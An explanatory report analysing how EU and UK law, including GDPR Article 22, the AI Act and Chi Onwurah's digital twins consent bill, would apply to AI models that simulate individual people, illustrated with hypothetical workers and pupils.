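Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatically rejecting a job application or dismissing an employee would normally qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the employer relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

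A manager who approves whatever the twin recommends does not avoid Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. By the same reasoning, a vendor's forecast that Ruth will resign could count as a decision if her employer relied heavily on it. Article 22 would not apply if a manager genuinely weighed the forecast against other evidence. It also would not usually apply when directors choose between restructuring plans after seeing a group average, even if Ruth later loses her job under the chosen plan.

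The Commission also proposed changes to Article 22 that EDRi regarded as weakening it. According to EDRi, the member states' first compromise dropped them.

### The AI Act's high-risk uses and bans

The EU's AI Act imposes duties according to what a system is for. In employment, its high-risk uses include recruitment, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or traits, and monitoring performance. In education, they include deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes and assessing what level of education someone should receive. Providers can sometimes argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does only minor or preparatory work, but not if it profiles people, as a model trained to reproduce an employee's or pupil's behaviour would.

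High-risk systems need risk management, logging and human oversight, and employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using one. A twin that helps to choose whom to dismiss is clearly high-risk. The workforce testbed is harder to classify because it forecasts reactions to a policy and isn't meant to judge individuals. It would be much closer to qualifying as high-risk if managers used it to monitor named employees.

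These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. For stand-alone systems in employment and education, they now start on 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight.

The Act's main bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that enforcement depends on whether member states have set up those authorities.

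One ban covers AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, where this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Another covers AI that exploits someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The first ban might apply if the manager used rehearsal to choose a lie to tell Ruth, and she lost much of her income as a result. A truthful message whose timing was chosen through rehearsal would be harder to challenge, and Ruth would first have to discover the rehearsal.

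The Act also bans most AI that infers emotions at work or in education. The Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes how someone types but not what they write. A testbed that simulates employees' feelings could therefore use Ruth's questionnaire answers without breaching this ban, but it could not infer her mood from her typing rhythm.

The table sets the evidence for four uses of twins beside the European rules and the two proposals.

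| Use | Evidence | European law | What proposals would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-level testing | Real and simulated effects ranked similarly in five experiments, but simulated effects were about five times too large | Needs a legal basis and a compatible purpose; the research provisions may help a genuine study | Vaid and Whillans would allow it with consent, query logs, outside audit and disclosure to staff, followed by a real pilot |
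| Individual support | Little gain in accuracy over demographics on new questions; better results on familiar survey topics | Needs a legal basis; high-risk duties from December 2027 if a system evaluates learning or monitors workers | Bonagiri and colleagues would allow it with separate permissions, a right to challenge the model and no silent reuse |
| Hiring or dismissal | At a correlation of 0.20, a twin puts a person in the correct half about 56 times in 100 | Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Vaid and Whillans would block their platform's output from reviews and discipline; Bonagiri and colleagues would require independent review |
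| Targeted persuasion | Mixed results for tailored messages; neither study tested rehearsal on twins | Purpose limitation applies; the AI Act has banned some harmful manipulation since February 2025 | Bonagiri and colleagues would require separate permission to intervene, and suggest banning political manipulation with twins |

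## The British bill to require consent for digital twins

Those European rules cover personal data or AI in general. On 9 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, a British Labour MP, asked the House of Commons for a law specifically about digital twins. Onwurah is a former engineer who chairs the Commons science, innovation and technology committee. Her bill would ban creating a digital twin without the explicit consent of the person it represents.

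Onwurah was already worried about advertising in February 2025, when she told the Commons that social media advertisers and others were "effectively generating digital twins of us all", and that the people represented did not control them (the debate is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*). That July her committee called for a right to reset the algorithms that platforms use. In *Dame Chi Onwurah MP brings to Parliament a ground-breaking bill*, Onwurah (2026) complains that no such right has followed. Her bill would go further by requiring platforms to get permission before turning someone's preferences into a model.

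### Ten minutes in the Commons

Under the ten-minute rule, a backbench MP gets up to ten minutes to argue for a new bill, and one opponent may reply for as long. If the House agrees, the bill gets its first reading without debate, and the MP names a day for the second reading, the first full debate. The bill doesn't need a complete text at its first reading. Onwurah sums up her speech in her September newsletter, *Bringing back hope!*, as a call to require people's consent before AI and digital services use their likeness.

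The bill had its first reading that day. UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026), last updated on 10 September, shows no later stage as complete. UK Parliament gave Friday 13 November as the date for the second reading.

Such a date guarantees very little. Bills from individual MPs normally share 13 Fridays a session, and those whose sponsors won a place in a ballot go first. After 2.30 p.m. a single MP can stop any remaining bill that day by calling out "object". Private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, which covers another MP's bill. One ten-minute-rule bill that succeeded, in 2019, was very short and had government backing. It removed the expiry date on a power that lets national museums return art lost in the Nazi era. Howse (2026) thought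 Onwurah's bill unlikely to pass without government support, in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*.

Ministers could still draw on the bill. Privacy International answered a government call for evidence in September on data regulation and AI with *PI's response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The government had also promised a summer consultation on digital replicas, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*.

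### Four objects and a provisional definition

Onwurah's three-page briefing, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, provisionally defines a digital twin as a "digital replica or electronic representation of an individual" created with a computer or other technology to simulate "human appearance and/or cognitive performance". It must also have characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality, values or preferences.

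Onwurah's definition could cover a twin that only writes text, because it includes the words "cognitive performance". California's AB 2602 requires a voice or a face, and China's draft measures require a human appearance, so neither clearly covers such a twin.

A clone built from Ruth's messages is the easiest case because it is meant to write as she would, with her personality. But the ban would require only her consent, not that of Piet or anyone else who wrote to her. It would not have helped the 2,949 correspondents in Wellyanto and colleagues' archive, because the archive's owner was copying himself.

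Ines's embedding is harder to classify. Its 768 numbers are an electronic representation of her, but they don't simulate her until someone runs them through the shared model. A vendor that kept the numbers and rented the model from another company could argue that it had never made a twin. The bill could rule out this argument by covering a representation that works "alone or together with other software".

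The phrase "cognitive performance" makes it unclear whether the ban covers LongNAP, the Stanford phone-use predictor. Psychologists generally use the phrase for how well someone remembers, concentrates or solves problems. A court might read it more broadly, and LongNAP's written notes about Ruth's habits would support that reading. A simpler program that only predicted which app she would open next might fall outside the ban, although it could reveal her whole daily routine.

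An advertiser's profile of Ruth lists preferences but doesn't simulate her thinking, so the bill's definition probably wouldn't cover it either, which is odd for a bill partly about targeted advertising. In her press release, Onwurah promises a definition that covers any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences. The bill's long title, the formal statement of its scope, is nearly as broad. It covers software that uses or holds personal data to model a person's "preferences or behaviours", and all four objects fit that description.

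The wide version covers far too much. A music service that suggests songs would need explicit consent, as would a supermarket app that infers who drinks oat milk. People would soon accept these requests without reading them, as they do with cookie banners, and might unknowingly agree to a twin that answers in their name.

The narrow version could also restrict satire, because an animated caricature of a prime minister simulates a human appearance and has speech and a personality. The briefing doesn't list satire or journalism among its example exemptions, but it leaves room for others.

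A better definition would cover any system built to predict or reproduce what one identifiable person would say, choose or do, and exclude software that only adjusts a service for its user. Advertising profiles would still be borderline, because they are used to predict what a person will click.

### What the bill would add to the UK GDPR

An organisation that builds a twin in Britain already needs a legal basis, but consent is only one of several. The bill would make consent the only legal basis for twins, so Ruth's employer could no longer rely on legitimate interest, nor a state school on its public task. Even for a twin built from ordinary activity logs, consent would have to be explicit, a standard that Article 9 normally applies only to sensitive data such as health records. The person would have to agree in a clear statement, for instance by signing "I agree to a model that predicts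 how I work".

A ban only on creating twins would leave gaps. Someone who bought a finished adapter of Ruth, or received one from abroad, would not have created it. The ban would not by itself require platforms to seek consent for the models they already hold, which Onwurah says represent billions of people. It also would not settle what happens to a twin when its subject withdraws consent. The UK GDPR's right to erasure would help with all of these, but a bill about twins should also cover keeping and using them.

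The bill could add the most to existing protections in private life. If Ruth's estranged husband builds a twin of her on his own laptop, the household exemption in data protection law may cover him, but a free-standing ban could still apply. It is unclear whether Onwurah intends this, since her press release is about technology companies.

Her briefing mentions no regulator, penalty or right to sue. Equity, the performers' union, describes current enforcement of the GDPR as "completely lacking" in its Megaphone UK petition, *Protect Performers*. If the union is right, a further duty to get consent would change little unless someone enforced it.

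The briefing proposes that children's consent "cannot be given below the age of thirteen", which could mean either that parents must consent for younger children or that nobody can. UK law already lets children consent to online services from 13, with a parent's authorisation below that age. If parents could consent to a twin, the bill would mostly repeat this rule with a stricter form of consent. If nobody could, it would be unlawful to build a model of eleven-year-old Ines, even for a tutor that she and her parents wanted. A more selective amendment to the 2025 data bill, described in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, proposed a special consent rule for social networks that personalise content and exempted learning platforms that use data solely for education.

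The exemption for "educational research purposes" is just as ambiguous. It could mean research about education, which would cover a British project like the Pencil Code study but not one like LongNAP, or research at universities, which would exempt nearly all academic twins. The 1,052 people in Stanford's bank agreed to be simulated, so a British version could meet the bill's main requirement without an exemption. A British version of the Pencil Code study would need the exemption, because nobody could realistically contact the owners of 1.3 million old usernames.

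The exemption also needs to end when the research does. Ross and colleagues released a trained model to the public, and anyone can download the Columbia panel's answers. A company that uses this kind of material to build or run a twin for its own purposes should need the consent of the people concerned. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, commercial and privately funded work can count as scientific research under UK data protection law. If the bill borrowed that definition, a company might claim the exemption from the start by calling a bank of simulated customers research.

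The UK GDPR already excludes dead people, and the proposed exemption would keep them outside the ban. After Ruth's death, her family could build a twin from her messages. The wholesaler could also build one from her work log, and her family could not use the bill to object.

### Rights in faces and voices

Onwurah cites Tennessee, Denmark and France as examples. The table compares their rules with the NO FAKES Act, a bill in the United States Congress.

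| Measure | What it protects | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024 | A person's name, photograph, voice and likeness | Unauthorised commercial use, publishing a voice or likeness, and supplying tools made mainly to copy them |
| Denmark's draft of 2025 | Physical characteristics, such as face and voice, against realistic digital imitation | Making the imitation available to the public |
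| Article 226-8 of the French criminal code | A person's image and words against fake visual or audio content | Sharing the content with anyone else, unless it is obviously artificial or labelled as such |
| NO FAKES Act, as reintroduced in 2025 | A voice or visual likeness that people can readily identify | Publishing highly realistic replicas, and supplying products designed mainly to make them |

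The French and Danish rules are narrower than the briefing suggests. It says the French code prohibits creating deepfakes, but Article 226-8 punishes sharing them, and a clear label avoids the offence. It also says Denmark gives citizens "full ownership rights" over their likenesses, but the 2025 draft would let people object when someone publishes a realistic imitation of them, with exceptions for satire and parody. The briefing treats the Danish change as law, whereas Harbottle & Lewis' *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights*, written before mid-March 2026, calls it a proposed bill. By June, Clifford Chance's *Minding your personal business* (2026) listed Denmark among countries with statutory provisions on personality rights.

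Sponsors reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in both houses of Congress in April 2025. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the present term ends. One of its rules would suit behavioural twins well. It would let a living adult license a replica for at most ten years, in a signed contract that reasonably describes the intended uses.

None of these measures clearly protects Ruth against a twin that only writes text. Tennessee's Act, which protects her name, might stop a company from selling the twin as "Ask Ruth", but the company could rename the product and keep selling it.

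Britain offers even less protection. Macfarlanes' *Protect yourself at all times* says that no single regime in English law lets people control their image, likeness, voice or identity. The darts player Luke Littler has therefore registered a photograph of his face as a trade mark. RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* notes that intellectual property law also gives people only limited control over their "style", which is the closest of these terms to a pattern of behaviour.

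The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a section on digital replicas, and the European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the government is considering a new "personality right" among other options. Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas* (2026) describes a similar recommendation from a House of Lords committee. Both proposals came out of work on copyright and the creative industries, where the usual complaint is about a copied voice or face.

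Rights of this kind depend on recognition. A listener may recognise Li Yao's cloned voice in an advertisement, but nobody who sees an approved invoice can tell that Ruth's twin approved it. Celebrities can sue over false endorsements under the English law of passing off, but the claim requires a reputation that customers rely on, and few people outside Ruth's office know how she handles invoices.

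A good reason not to make habits into property is that people learn their jobs by copying one another. Piet may have learned from Ruth to check payment terms, and she may have learned it from an old manager. If Ruth owned the habit, Piet would need her permission to do his job properly. A law about personal data avoids this problem because it depends on what data the builder used, not on whether the result resembles Ruth. Piet could still copy her from memory, but the wholesaler would need her consent to train a model on her log. The bill's long title, which refers to personal data, is therefore a better basis for a law on behavioural twins than the "likeness" in Onwurah's newsletter.

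### Ownership, duties on developers and identity theft

A property-like right over her data and simulated self would let Ruth not only veto her twin but also license it, sue anyone who used it without permission and leave the right to her children. Tennessee already treats names, photographs, voices and likenesses this way. But an employer can ask a new recruit to sign away any right she can sell, and Cullen and Li's model suggests that workers who sell their data one by one may all end up worse off. Making the right impossible to give up would prevent an outright sale, though a long licence could have much the same effect. It is also unclear who would own a conversation, since much of the value of Ruth's messages to Piet may lie in his replies.

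Other proposals put more responsibility on the companies that make AI. *It's Time the Law Caught Up With AI* (Butler, 2026) describes another British bill, introduced by Dawn Butler, also a Labour MP. The bill would require consent before anyone uses AI to generate a person's likeness, let people sue over breaches, create criminal offences and oblige AI providers to address misuse. Her examples are mostly faked voices and images. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee of MPs and peers has recommended due diligence duties for both AI developers and the organisations that use their systems.

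The developer of a general model often cannot tell whether a customer is copying someone without consent. A colleague skill is a folder of ordinary instructions, and a request to "reply as Ruth would" could come from Ruth. To check, the developer would have to read private prompts and ask for proof of consent. It could not check at all if the model ran on the customer's own computer. Tennessee's law is more practical because it covers only tools made mainly for copying people. A similar rule could cover services that sell twins without making every chatbot company responsible for twins its customers make.

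Treating an unauthorised twin as identity theft is appealing when the twin deceives someone. English law has no separate offence of identity theft, but the Fraud Act 2006 covers dishonest false statements made to gain money or property or to cause someone else to lose it. The Act also covers making programs or data for use in fraud, so it could apply to a clone of Ruth built to borrow money from her landlord. It would not normally apply if her husband used the clone only to learn from her sister where she was living, a gap that a new offence could fill.

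It would miss most of the other harms, because impersonation requires deceiving someone. A manager who rehearses a request on Ruth's twin knows it isn't Ruth, and a vendor that predicts Ines's progress doesn't pretend to be her. A criminal court would also usually need proof of the builder's intent, which is hard to find when the twin is on a private computer.

Consent is also a weak protection when people cannot safely refuse. Onwurah's bill uses the UK GDPR's definition, under which consent must be freely given. If regulators applied that strictly, few employers could get valid consent from their staff, and the bill would nearly ban twins of employees. Ruth could not have one even if she wanted it to answer routine questions during her holidays. If regulators applied it loosely, the wholesaler would get all its staff to sign consent forms. Ruth might then be worse off than she is now, because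 an employer that relies on legitimate interest must at least show that the twin is necessary and weigh her interests against its own.

Parliament could instead ban particular uses of a digital twin, such as choosing whom to dismiss or secretly testing ways to pressure the person it models, even if that person has consented. This would protect people who are afraid to refuse, but it would also override those who would willingly agree. Parliament would also have to keep adding to the list of banned uses as employers and vendors found new ones.
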